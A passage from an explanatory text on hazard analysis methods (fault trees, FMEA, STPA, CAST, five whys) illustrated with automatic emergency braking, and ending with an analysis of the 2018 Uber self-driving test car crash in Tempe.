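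Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would only cut the total from 0.0011 to 0.00102, because the same rain blinds all three. If all misses were independent, it would cut the total from 0.00012 to about 0.00002. The money would be better spent on a sensor that works in the rain, or on making the car slow down when it rains.

VDA recommends a separate common cause analysis to look for such links. The team asks, for example, what happens if the main power supply fails, a data connection goes down or several functions receive bad data from the same sensor. It also looks at shared software libraries, code generation tools and the development process, since two supposedly independent components can contain the same mistake if the same people wrote the requirements for both. VDA warns that the analysis takes a lot of time and its result depends partly on the analysts' judgement when nobody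 has documented all the dependencies.

Leaving out shared causes of failure can make any system with backups look more reliable than it is. Jahanian analyzes an industrial safety system with two detection paths and two identical valves, either of which can contain the hazard. The calculated probability that the system is out of action is 0.000045, and 95 percent of that comes from the chance that both valves have failed. The calculation assumes the valves fail independently. If a tenth of their failures had a shared cause, such as a bad batch or a careless maintenance crew, the system's probability of being out of action would be about 15 times as high.

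### Where the numbers come from

For hardware, engineers can often estimate a basic event's probability from how frequently similar parts have failed. They also need to know how long a fault can go unnoticed. An emergency brake is idle almost all the time, so its actuator could be broken for months before anyone needs it. If a part has a failure rate $\lambda$ per hour and someone tests it every $\tau$ hours, a simplified form of Jahanian's formula gives the probability of finding it broken at a random moment:

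$$q \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

The formula divides by 2 because a fault that arises between two tests goes undetected, on average, for half the interval. Suppose the actuator fails once in a million hours of driving. If the car tests it at the start of every one-hour trip, $q$ is 0.0000005. If a mechanic tests the same actuator once a year, after 400 hours of driving, $q$ is 0.0002, which is more than the total for the whole brake in the independent case.

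Sensor misses are harder to define. A camera takes many pictures a second, and may miss a van in one and find it in the next. A miss lasting a tenth of a second may not matter, but one lasting half a second can use up the margin for stopping. The analyst therefore can't assign a definite probability to "the camera misses the object" without adding a deadline, such as the moment the car reaches the collision imminent braking distance. Even with a deadline, the fault tree treats braking as a single yes-or-no event, although the real brake is controlled by a loop that keeps measuring and correcting.

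Software is harder still because engineers have no reliable statistics on programming errors. VDA therefore recommends fault trees for software mainly to find critical combinations. The 0.00001 for the controller would be defensible for its circuit board but little more than a guess for its program.

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that someone early in the Apollo programme calculated the probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back. The answer was so low that it discouraged NASA from calculating such risks, and the agency relied on FMEA and other methods without probabilities until after the Challenger accident in 1986. A discouraging result is a bad reason to stop calculating, especially since comparisons between cut sets can be useful even if the total probability is wrong. If heavy rain is estimated to contribute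 50 times as much as the controller and the actuator together, the estimates would have to be very bad to change the order of priorities.

### When nothing has failed

Engineers who use FMEA or fault trees in the usual way assume that accidents come from failures and that they can list in advance how each part may fail. EverySpec, an online library of standards, calls fault tree analysis a "deductive, failure-based approach" in its entry for the NASA handbook. An FMEA worksheet has a column for the failure mode.

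The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is a good test of this assumption because the legs and the software both met their requirements. An analyst doing an FMEA of the leg sensors could well have written a row for "signals touchdown while the legs are unfolding". Engineers expected those signals, so the occurrence rating would have been as high as possible. But to fill in the effect, the analyst would have needed to know what the software did with the signal. If the software was not supposed to be running at that point, the natural entry would have been "no effect", with a severity of 1. The RPN and Action Priority would then both have been low, and the team would not have investigated further.

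A fault tree could have represented the accident correctly. Under the top event "engines shut down too early", an AND gate would connect "the legs send a touchdown signal as they unfold" with "the software is already running and stores the signal". Neither event is a failure, and both were practically certain to happen, so the probability of the combination would have been close to 1. Fault trees are well suited to combinations of likely and nearly harmless events, which Stamatelatos and colleagues argue are often more dangerous than a single rare disaster. But an analyst who works down from the engines by asking which parts could break has no particular reason to draw this gate. In a passage that PPI, an engineering training company, reproduces in its catalogue, the handbook states that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst considers realistic.

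FMEA and fault trees can deal with design errors as well as broken parts, because analysts can enter design errors as causes. VDA's list of typical causes for a software fault tree begins with incorrect requirements or specifications, and its FMEA guidance mentions incomplete requirements as a weakness to look for. Row 2 of the worksheet by Sulaman and colleagues lists an "erroneous specification" as a possible cause of the system miscalculating an object's speed.

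But the reply works better for recording design errors than for finding them. "Erroneous specification" could go into every row of every worksheet, and it doesn't tell an engineer which sentence of the specification to change. A useful entry would be "the specification does not tell the software to ignore touchdown signals from before the landing", but an engineer who can write that has already found the problem. VDA also cautions that an FMEA can cover only the states and functions the team knows about, and leaves out whatever nobody specified. Engineers have since adapted FMEA to trained models, partly by giving analysts more specific errors to look for.

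Design errors also don't fit the arithmetic well. For example, AEB software that always assumes a dry road brakes too late on a wet one. The tree above does not cover this, since its top event is "no automatic braking" and the car did brake. The analyst needs a second tree, with the top event "braking starts too late to avoid a collision" and a basic event "the road is wet and the software assumes it is dry". If one imminent collision in ten happens on a wet road, that basic event has a probability of 0.1, more than 800 times the total for the first tree. Component failure rates would not reveal the error, and a backup controller running the same software would make the same mistake.

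## Tracing hazards to unsafe control: STPA

Software that always assumes a dry road can run for years without failing, so analysts who look for failures have little reason to question it. Analysts using STPA look for commands that would be dangerous, then ask why a working system might issue them.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson and Thomas describe an accident involving navy aircraft that were ferrying missiles. In a planned test, one pilot aimed at the aircraft in front, as instructed, and fired a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software launched a live missile from a better position. Apparently nobody knew about this feature. The pilot and the software both did what they were supposed to do, but nothing in the system prevented the launch of a live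 missile at a friendly aircraft.

Leveson's general accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), covers cases like this. In *Engineering a Safer World* she treats safety as a control problem. A system has to stay within constraints, such as a minimum gap between cars, and accidents happen when those constraints aren't enforced well enough. She uses "control" broadly. For example, running a high-voltage circuit through a cabinet door controls the danger without a computer, because opening the door breaks the circuit. Backup parts, maintenance schedules and government regulation are controls too. Broken parts still cause accidents in this model, but analysts also have to explain why nothing prevented the breakage or made up for it.

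STPA is the hazard analysis method built on STAMP. It centres on the controller, a person or machine that makes decisions to keep a process within its constraints. The controller influences the process through control actions, such as a brake command, and receives feedback about the results. It uses this feedback to maintain a process model, which is its representation of the process and the surroundings. A thermostat's process model needs little more than the current temperature and the desired one. Leveson and Thomas call a process model's contents beliefs, although in software they are only stored values, such as "nearest object 40 metres ahead, stationary". A control algorithm chooses a command based on these values.

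A controller with a wrong process model can choose an unsafe action that would be reasonable if the model were correct. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* ordered the ship to leave its mooring because he wrongly thought the doors were closed. Poorly designed feedback can also mislead a controller. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator showed that a valve had moved when it had not, because the designers had wired it to show power to the valve rather than the valve's position.

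### Losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and identify the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their commands and their feedback.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could occur, or how a correct command could have no effect.

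Sharma and colleagues had planned to do a HARA on their driverless car, but decided to test whether STPA would work on something as small as an emergency brake. The losses they wanted to prevent were collisions and injuries to passengers. They give three examples of hazards. The car may get closer than the minimum safe distance to an object ahead that can move, or to a prohibited area such as the site of a landslide. It may also expose its occupants to harmful g-forces, for example by braking too hard.

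Sharma and colleagues draw the control structure as a single loop, from the AEB controller to the brakes, the car, the sensors and the state estimator, and back to the controller. The arrows represent information and commands, not necessarily physical cables. The researchers tried several versions of the diagram before deciding that more detail would add nothing.

The control diagram for an ordinary car would need a second controller, the driver, who has a separate process model and can operate the same brakes. Including both controllers raises the question of why neither might brake. The driver may not brake because she believes AEB will. AEB may not brake because her foot is on the accelerator, which its software treats as an override. The car would then hit the van even though both controllers' decisions were reasonable given the information available to them.

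Control structures can also include people outside the car. The one for driverless car testing in *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) includes test planners, trainers and programme managers as well as the safety driver.

### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, in which the controller does not give a needed command, gives a command that causes a hazard, gives a command at the wrong time, or applies a command for the wrong length of time. In the table, the first two unsafe control actions come from Sharma and colleagues, and the last is adapted from one of their examples, in which late sensor data keep the brakes on after the danger has passed. The others are illustrative. The requirements follow templates from Thomas.

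| Type | Unsafe control action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | AEB gives no brake command when the car is inside the collision imminent braking distance | AEB shall give a brake command whenever the car is inside that distance |
| Given, but too weak | AEB commands less force than the car needs inside that distance | AEB shall command at least the force needed |
| Given when it should not be | AEB commands hard braking with nothing to brake for | AEB shall not command hard braking unless there is something to brake for |
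| Wrong time | AEB gives the command too late | AEB shall give the command within 0.1 seconds of the object's being reported |
| Stopped too soon | AEB releases the brakes while a collision is still imminent | AEB shall keep braking until the car has stopped or the way is clear |
| Applied too long | AEB keeps braking after the obstacle has gone | AEB shall release the brakes within 0.2 seconds of the way being clear |

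Several rows resemble the HAZOP on the same command, though the six guide words used there did not cover duration. STPA is also stricter about context. Analysts can't classify "AEB brakes hard" as safe or unsafe without specifying what is in front of the car. They must describe the true situation, because the controller's beliefs about it are a possible cause of the unsafe action, and causes are identified in the next step.

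An entry stays on the list even if a safeguard already exists. A driver might brake when AEB does not, but in the worst case she is looking at her phone. Even if she were watching the road, no designer would want AEB to withhold the command.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible, since a command is either missing or given, and a given command can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. Completeness here means only that every unsafe control action fits somewhere in the table, so analysts still have to think of each one. For example, stopping for a cardboard box is usually harmless, but it is dangerous on a level crossing with a train coming. An analyst who never considers level crossings will miss this case.

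The third step can also reveal gaps in the first. Suppose AEB brakes when nothing is in the way, gently enough not to hurt the passengers but suddenly enough that a lorry hits the car from behind. None of Sharma and colleagues' three example hazards covers this, because two concern the distance to something else and the third concerns g-forces from braking. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to go back and add a hazard when they find an unsafe control action that matches none of the existing ones. The new hazard here might be "the car slows so suddenly that a following vehicle cannot avoid it".

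### Why the brake command is missing

The first row of the table describes the most obvious danger, in which a collision is imminent and AEB does nothing. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might withhold a command. It may have broken down or lost power, its algorithm may be wrong, another controller may have sent it an unsafe instruction, or its process model may be wrong. The process model may be wrong because the controller received false information, misinterpreted correct information, or received information late or not at all, or because the design lacks the feedback the controller needs.

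One example is an airliner's automatic brake, which slows the aircraft after landing. If the wheels skid, an anti-skid function pulses the brakes, and the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero. The measurement is accurate, but the software may wrongly infer from it that the aircraft has stopped, and so stop braking while the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

For the car, Sharma and colleagues trace the missing brake command to a wrong prediction of another road user's path. The controller compares that path with the car's own, calculates that the two stay far enough apart, and does not brake. Sharma and colleagues suggest poor image processing as a possible cause of the wrong prediction. Leveson and Thomas would want a fuller explanation, because engineers cannot prevent bad information without knowing what causes it.

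Here is one way to complete the scenario, with invented figures. A car is travelling at 50 km/h, and a cyclist ahead is riding at 18 km/h along the edge of the road, outside the car's path. When the car is 20 metres behind her, she starts to pull out around a parked van. The object detector's position readings always jump about a little, so the programmers made the state estimator smooth them over time. As a result, the estimator takes 1.5 seconds to detect that she has changed direction.

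By then the gap is less than 7 metres. If the brakes need another half second to take effect and then slow the car at 8 m/s², the car needs more than 9 metres to avoid her. It hits her while travelling about 24 km/h faster than she is. The camera captured her the whole time, the estimator worked as its programmers intended, and the controller correctly applied its rule to a wrong path.

The resulting requirement is "When a cyclist starts to move towards the car's path, the state estimator shall update her predicted path within 0.5 seconds." The gap would then be almost 16 metres when AEB commands braking, and the car would slow to her speed with about 6 metres to spare.

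But with less smoothing, a random jump in the detector's output can look like a cyclist pulling out, so the new requirement adds another cause of unnecessary AEB braking. The analysts have to return to that row of the table and look for a way to satisfy both requirements. They could add feedback by having the estimator also report how uncertain its prediction is. The car could then slow gently when a cyclist approaches a parked van, and brake hard only once she clearly pulls out.

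STPA also covers cases where the command is correct but has no effect. AEB may command full braking in time, but the actuator may be broken or the road may be covered in ice.

### How the published analysis looked for causes

Sharma and colleagues wanted a more systematic way to find causes than brainstorming. They took four parts of the loop (sensors, controller, actuator and controlled process) and considered what would happen if information were missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed at each. For each of these 16 cases they considered four possible causes, which gives 64 combinations. The causes were an attacker faking a signal, a component failure, an unmet electrical requirement and a communication failure.

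*Considering Safety and Security in AV Functions* (Sharma, 2019), a thesis on the same analysis, gives one set of these. In each, the software cannot calculate an object's path because the reading from the car's speed sensor is missing, for a different one of the four reasons. The thesis also gives one of the resulting technical requirements, that the sensor interface must keep working after a fault and meet ASIL D.

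This grid is thorough, but all four reasons are faults or attacks. The smoothing in the cyclist example is neither, and a sensor interface built to ASIL D would have delivered her position perfectly without preventing the crash. Leveson and Thomas warn that listing single causes without a scenario essentially turns STPA into an FMEA, and this grid comes close to doing that. The discussion of wrongly predicted paths goes further than the grid, because image processing can be poor even when no part is broken.

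Sharma and colleagues also wrote twelve detailed scenarios, some about feedback, but dropped them because the causes began to repeat after the first three. This seems more likely to have happened because the grid offered the same four reasons every time than because they had found all the important causes by then.

### Do STPA's causes include all the others?

Sharma and colleagues repeat a claim from Leveson's work that the causes found with STPA are a superset of those found with other techniques. If this were true, a team that had done an STPA would not need a fault tree to find causes.

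Leveson and Thomas base a version of this claim on the accident model. The older methods are based on the assumption that an accident is a chain of events, usually failures, each leading to the next. In STAMP, a control should have prevented or contained each event in such a chain. Failure chains are therefore a special case of inadequate control, and tools based on STAMP "can include" everything the older tools find.

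Every cause in the emergency brake's fault tree has a place in STPA. A failed AEB controller is one of the four reasons for a missing command. A failed actuator explains why a correct command has no effect. If the camera and radar both miss an object, whether separately or because of the same heavy rain, the process model is wrong. A cause that didn't fit would be hard to find, because in STAMP almost anything that could have prevented an accident is a control.

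That makes the claim about the model close to true by definition, but it does not tell us which causes a team of analysts will record. It is defensible to say that STPA "can include" these causes, but calling its results a "superset" is a prediction that has to be tested by comparing analyses. *Engineering a Safer World* reports one such comparison, on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, in which STPA found all the causes in the fault tree and some others. But Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, still describes scientific comparisons with traditional tools as "beginning".

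STPA can miss problems. Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, recalls that the software researcher Daniel Jackson took an example from Leveson's book and analysed it with Alloy, a language for checking designs by computer. Jackson found problems that the STPA had missed. One of Ladkin's colleagues then began a third kind of analysis and found problems that Jackson seemed to have missed. This shows that an STPA by the method's own inventor was incomplete, but it does not refute the superset claim, since neither of the other two analyses was an FMEA or a fault tree.

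Ladkin agrees that the older methods miss hazards, and gives the example of a Boeing 777 that pitched without any command after leaving Perth in 2005, because of a software error that the usual techniques had not found. But he thinks engineers could improve a lot by adding completeness checks to the methods they already use, without learning a new theory of accidents. He is wary of generalizing too far from one reworked example, though he disagrees with people who dismiss all such examples on the grounds that any student can improve a technique to suit a particular case. Because so many papers show gaps in the older methods, he thinks engineers who rely on those methods will very likely miss something.

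Supporters of STPA can reply that a poor analysis is the analysts' fault. Thomas tells newcomers that they need training and practice with a qualified instructor. This is reasonable, but defenders of FMEA make the same excuse. Ladkin describes companies that answer criticism of FMEA by insisting that their own engineers do it properly.

### Dependence on the diagram

An STPA can only be as good as its control structure. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that this diagram does not usually show physical relationships, such as how close parts are or how a fire would spread. A camera and a radar may be separate boxes in the diagram but sit behind the same glass, where one patch of mud can cover both. Sharma and colleagues' diagram puts all the sensors that watch the road in a single box, so it does not prompt anyone to ask what happens when the camera and the radar disagree.

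Leveson and Thomas reply that analysts can start with an incomplete diagram and refine it as they go. They add that mistakes about who controls whom rarely matter much. For example, if analysts label a command as feedback, they won't consider it in the third step, but they will find the same scenario in the fourth, which covers missing and delayed feedback.

This answers the worry about mislabelled arrows better than the one about missing boxes. Sharma and colleagues treat AEB as independent of the normal braking system, but their diagram has no box for the software that does the ordinary driving. Analysts who use it are therefore unlikely to ask what happens if that software accelerates while AEB is braking. Leveson and Thomas's list of possible causes includes conflicting commands, so analysts could still think of this, but without help from the diagram. FMEA has a similar weakness, because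 a part missing from the parts list gets no row in the table.

### No probabilities

A finished STPA does not show which scenarios are most likely. In the fault tree with a shared cause, heavy rain accounted for more than 90 percent of the times the brake did nothing. In an STPA, rain and a broken actuator would be two entries in the same list.

Leveson and Thomas consider this a strength. They argue that nobody can know the likelihood of a hazard before a detailed design exists, or even afterwards if the system depends heavily on software. People are also bad at estimating the probability of rare events. On real projects, Leveson and Thomas have often seen teams dismiss hazards as marginal or extremely unlikely when STPA showed plausible ways for them to occur.

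They suggest ranking results by the losses they can lead to. This works for a system whose losses range from a death to a late departure, but it is little use for an emergency brake, because every row in the table can end in a fatal crash. *Engineering a Safer World* describes how engineers assessing the safety of the US missile defence system instead gave priority to changes involving the control actions that did most to keep the system out of a hazardous state. Leveson now defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures.

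That definition is helpful when a hazard has no control, since the team needs to add one. It is less helpful for choosing between two imperfect controls. Suppose a carmaker can afford either a sensor that works in heavy rain or software that makes the car slow down in it. To find out which would prevent more crashes, engineers need the probability that each would work, which they can estimate from weather records and road tests. They don't need probabilities to correct the smoothing error, because it will recur whenever a cyclist pulls out at the wrong moment, and they can fix it once they have found it, however often that happens.

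## What a root cause is, and how causes are traced after an accident

In the cyclist example, the hazard was the car getting too close to her, and one cause was the smoothing that delayed the estimate of her path. Hazard analysts look for such causes before anyone is hurt. According to *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013), all hazard analysis methods share this goal.

Accident investigators have only one sequence of events to explain, and they have evidence about it, such as recorded data, wreckage and witnesses. An analyst working before any accident has to list both heavy rain and a broken actuator as reasons a vehicle might fail to brake, whereas an investigator can look up the weather and test the actuator. But investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were at the time.

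### What people mean by a root cause

Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, defines A as a causal factor of B if B would not have occurred had A not occurred. The definition applies to one particular occasion, so if a car hit a van because rain blinded the car's sensors, the rain was a causal factor, even though a broken actuator could have led to the same crash on another day.

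Too many things pass this test for it to be very useful. If the driver had left home ten minutes later, the van would have been gone. A root cause is a cause whose removal would have prevented the event and would also prevent it from happening again. Suppose a worn seal leaked and the brakes lost pressure. A new seal would have prevented that crash, but it will eventually wear out too. If the service schedule never told mechanics to inspect the seal, correcting the schedule would have prevented the crash and should prevent others like it.

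The two halves of this definition need different evidence. Data from the crash can show that a loss of pressure caused it, but the claim that a better schedule will prevent the next one is a prediction about many cars and garages. Johnson notes that root causes depend on a more general idea of causality than causal factors do.

### Five whys and the fishbone diagram

The simplest way to look for a root cause is the "five whys", which Toyota made famous:

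1. State exactly what happened.
2. Ask why it happened, and check the answer against the evidence.
3. Ask why that happened, and continue until the answer is something whose correction would stop the problem from recurring. Five questions is a rule of thumb.
4. Correct it, and check that the problem does not come back.

Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind much of Toyota's production system, gave the example of a machine that stopped because an overload had blown a fuse. The overload occurred because a bearing lacked oil. The pump was not drawing enough oil because its shaft had worn, and the shaft had worn because the pump had no strainer to keep out metal scraps. A new fuse alone would soon have blown too, so the pump needed a strainer.

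The five whys method works well here because the oil follows a single path and a mechanic can check each link. When an event has several causes, a team using the method follows only one of them at each step unless it starts a second chain.

A team can collect more causes with a cause-and-effect diagram, or fishbone, which the Japanese quality expert Kaoru Ishikawa popularised. The team writes the event at the right-hand end of a horizontal line and draws a slanting line, or bone, for each category of cause. Common categories are people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and surroundings. The team suggests causes for each bone, asks why each one arose, and adds the answers as smaller bones. It then checks which suggestions the evidence supports.

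In a fishbone diagram for "the car braked too late", the team might write "wet road" under surroundings, "no measurement of grip" under measurement and "we tested only on dry tracks" under methods. All three belong in the diagram, but it has no equivalent of a fault tree's AND gate, so it doesn't show that the wet road mattered only because the software assumed a dry one.

### CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is Leveson's counterpart to STPA for accidents that have already happened. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture notes, demonstrates it on Comair Flight 5191, which crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after taking off from the wrong runway. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, did the analysis. In outline, the steps are:

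1. Name the accident, the hazard behind it and the safety constraint that did not hold. In Lexington, the hazard was an aircraft operating on the wrong runway.
2. Examine the physical process for failures and unsafe interactions. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, but the runway was too short for it.
3. Work upwards through the controllers, adding each one that helps to explain why the control below it was inadequate.
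4. For each controller, write down its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the flaws in its process model and the context in which it acted.

The crew believed they were on runway 22 but were on runway 26. The taxi route had changed during construction work, and their chart did not show the change. It was dark, the two runways looked very similar from the crew's position, and the airline had no set procedure for checking the compass against the runway heading.

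The airport had faxed the airline a notice about the taxiways, but the airline left it out of the crew's papers because it relied on the airport's recorded broadcast to mention it, which the broadcast didn't do. The air traffic controller, who was short of sleep and doing both the tower and radar jobs, cleared the crew for take-off while they were waiting at the wrong runway. Senior officials had said that two people should do those jobs, but only verbally, and the local managers took this as a preference.

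An investigator who traced the causes no further than the crew would probably have recommended that pilots check the signs more carefully. Nelson's analysis gives reasons why a competent crew didn't check them. *Engineering a Safer World* treats "could have" and "should have" in an accident report as symptoms of hindsight. After an accident, an investigator can always name a better decision, but that doesn't explain why the actual one made sense to the person who made it.

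### Is there a root cause to find?

The case for looking for a root cause rests on three premises:

1. Every accident has a cause whose removal would have prevented it and would prevent a repetition.
2. Investigators can find this cause by working backwards from the accident.
3. They have a good reason to stop there, and not earlier or later.

An accident usually has several causes rather than a single root cause. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, a major accident almost always involves an operator's error, a flawed management decision, a design flaw, a weak safety culture and poor regulation. Leveson calls settling on one of these "root cause seduction". Believing in a single cause gives people an illusion of control, but they then fix a symptom and have the same accident again.

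Sometimes no single cause passes the test. If mud covers the camera and the controller crashes in the same second, fixing only one of them would not have made the car brake. A fault tree shows the two failures as separate cut sets, but it is not obvious what "the root cause" would refer to.

Some causes are necessary for an accident to happen but are outside the control of the people trying to prevent another one. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian and fled, and a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane then struck her. The taxi braked hard and stopped, but did not detect that she was underneath, and dragged her as it tried to reach a safer stopping place. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) accepts that none of this would have happened without the first driver. But Cruise could not control other drivers, whereas it could require its cars to check for someone underneath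 before moving again.

Many practitioners respond that an accident can have several root causes. This answers the objection but removes much of the method's appeal, because a team with six root causes still has to decide what to do about each one.

Working backwards is also less reliable than it looks in Ohno's example, because most "why" questions about an accident have more than one true answer. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that investigators typically settle on an error by someone directly involved, such as a pilot, process operator or train driver. That person is closest to the accident in the chain of events and usually the easiest to ask about. A missing safeguard is harder to find because nobody may have decided to leave it out.

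The pump's missing strainer had a cause too. Perhaps the designer had never seen a workshop with metal scraps on the floor, or the purchasing department wanted a cheaper pump. Rasmussen argues in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that investigators follow a pragmatic stopping rule when they trace the causes of an accident. They stop when they reach something familiar enough to serve as an explanation, or something they know how to fix. If he is right, a "root cause" is where the investigators stopped looking, and a programmer, a lawyer and a regulator will find different root causes for the same accident.

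Practitioners can accept nearly all of this and still defend the method. An inquiry has to end, and a factory cannot leave a machine idle while someone looks for ever earlier causes. If the aim is prevention, it is sensible to stop at the first cause that somebody can fix permanently. Ohno could justify adding the strainer on those grounds, without a theory of what distinguishes a root cause from other causes.

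This is a good defence of having a stopping rule, but what counts as "fixable" depends on who is investigating. A company that investigates itself can retrain an operator within a week, but it cannot easily fix its own budget pressures and may not want to write them down. Some evidence from outside the company also suggests that inquiries stop too soon. According to the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), regulators in several countries want more rigorous analyses that reach underlying causes.

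CAST needs a stopping rule as well. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson analyses an accident at a chemical plant called Citichem. She starts with the plant manager and moves on to head office, the fire brigade, the city council and finally the residents, who had not come to a public hearing. She adds that a full analysis would also cover state and federal government. Each step is reasonable, but investigators with a deadline have to decide whether the residents belong in the report. Investigators using either approach would do well to state where they stopped and why, so that readers can see which questions remain open.

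### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

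The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
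| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It assumed that an unknown object was stationary and that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a marked crossing only from the pedestrian's measured movement, and only if the classification stayed the same. So although the woman walked steadily towards the car's lane, the software never had enough history to predict her path. The car recorded no sensor or system failure. Under ISO 21448, the software's inability to predict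 her path would be a functional insufficiency.

The software normally kept its braking below 7 m/s² and increased it by no more than 5 m/s² each second. From just under 45 mph, stopping within those limits takes about 42 metres. The car could therefore have stopped for her within its normal limits until about 2.2 seconds before the impact. It then entered the hazardous state, in which the gap is shorter than the stopping distance.

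When only harder braking could prevent a collision, the software treated the situation as an emergency and withheld braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert her. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, which is again the hazard of needless braking. If the danger remained after the delay, the car would brake up to its limit only if that would avoid the collision. If it would not, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

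In Tempe the delay lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before the impact. The alert then sounded, the operator grabbed the wheel, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

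The operator looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction, and her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and still avoid the crash.

Uber had used two people per car until about five months earlier, when it gave both jobs to one operator. It had cameras pointing at operators but seldom reviewed the video, even though in less than a year it had caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones. It had no manager whose only job was safety.

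### What the board concluded

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while distracted by her phone. The NTSB lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also lists the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

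This fits Rasmussen's observation almost exactly, since the probable cause centers on the person nearest the crash. But the board's six recommendations concern Uber's safety management and federal and state oversight of testing, and none is just an instruction to operators to pay attention. The single probable cause therefore seems to have had little effect on the recommendations, although it may well have affected what the public remembered.

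The board doesn't assign blame, but prosecutors have to decide whether to charge anyone. *What's my role?* (2024), which analyses who was responsible for what in the crash, notes that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable.

An attentive operator, leaving the Volvo's own automatic braking on, or better software would each probably have saved the woman. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber replayed the crash with a software version from six months later, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds ahead and braked in time. By the first half of the definition, each of the three changes would have removed a root cause.

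Removing the one-second delay, another possible cause, would have achieved little on its own. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres away and could not stop within its braking limits, so the software would only have sounded the alert and begun its gentle slowdown a second earlier. If Uber had also let the car brake to soften an unavoidable impact, the car would still have had to build up braking force gradually. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any lag in the brakes, gives an impact at 30 to 35 mph. Raising the limit on build-up to 20 m/s² per second, as Uber did after the crash, reduces this to about 22 mph. Each of these three design choices made the others worse, so testing them one at a time understates how much they mattered.

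### Five whys and CAST on the same crash

Both of the following chains start from the same event, and the NTSB's findings broadly support every answer.

| | Following the operator | Following the software |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the car hit her? | The operator did not brake in time. | The software did not brake in time. |
| Why? | She was looking down. | It recognised the collision only 1.2 seconds ahead. |
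| Why? | She was watching her phone. | It predicted the wrong path. |
| Why? | She had grown complacent about the automation, and nobody stopped her. | It discarded her earlier positions at each change of classification. |
| Why? | Supervisors rarely checked the videos. | The designers relied on an object keeping the same classification. |

The first answer a team chooses determines which root cause it arrives at. A team of programmers would probably follow the software and a team of personnel managers the operator, and each could believe it had found the root cause. A fishbone diagram would at least put both on one page, with the phone under people and the lost positions under machines. But it would not show that Uber's reliance on the operator to act during the braking delay made the delay so dangerous.

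A CAST starts with the hazard and covers both. Based on the NTSB's findings, the main entries might be:

| Controller | Responsibility | Unsafe action | Beliefs and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Brake for people in the road | Planned no emergency braking until too late, then withheld it | Its model held a stationary object or a bicycle in the next lane |
| Operator | Watch the road and take over | Looked down for 5 of the last 6 seconds | She had driven the loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and probably expected the car to cope |
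| Uber's managers | Keep tests safe while the software is unfinished | Switched off the Volvo's brake, removed the second operator and rarely checked the first | They assumed an attentive operator would catch what the software missed, and wanted more cars on the road |
| State of Arizona | Protect the public during tests | Asked for no safety plan when a car had an operator | It apparently treated a person on board as sufficient protection |

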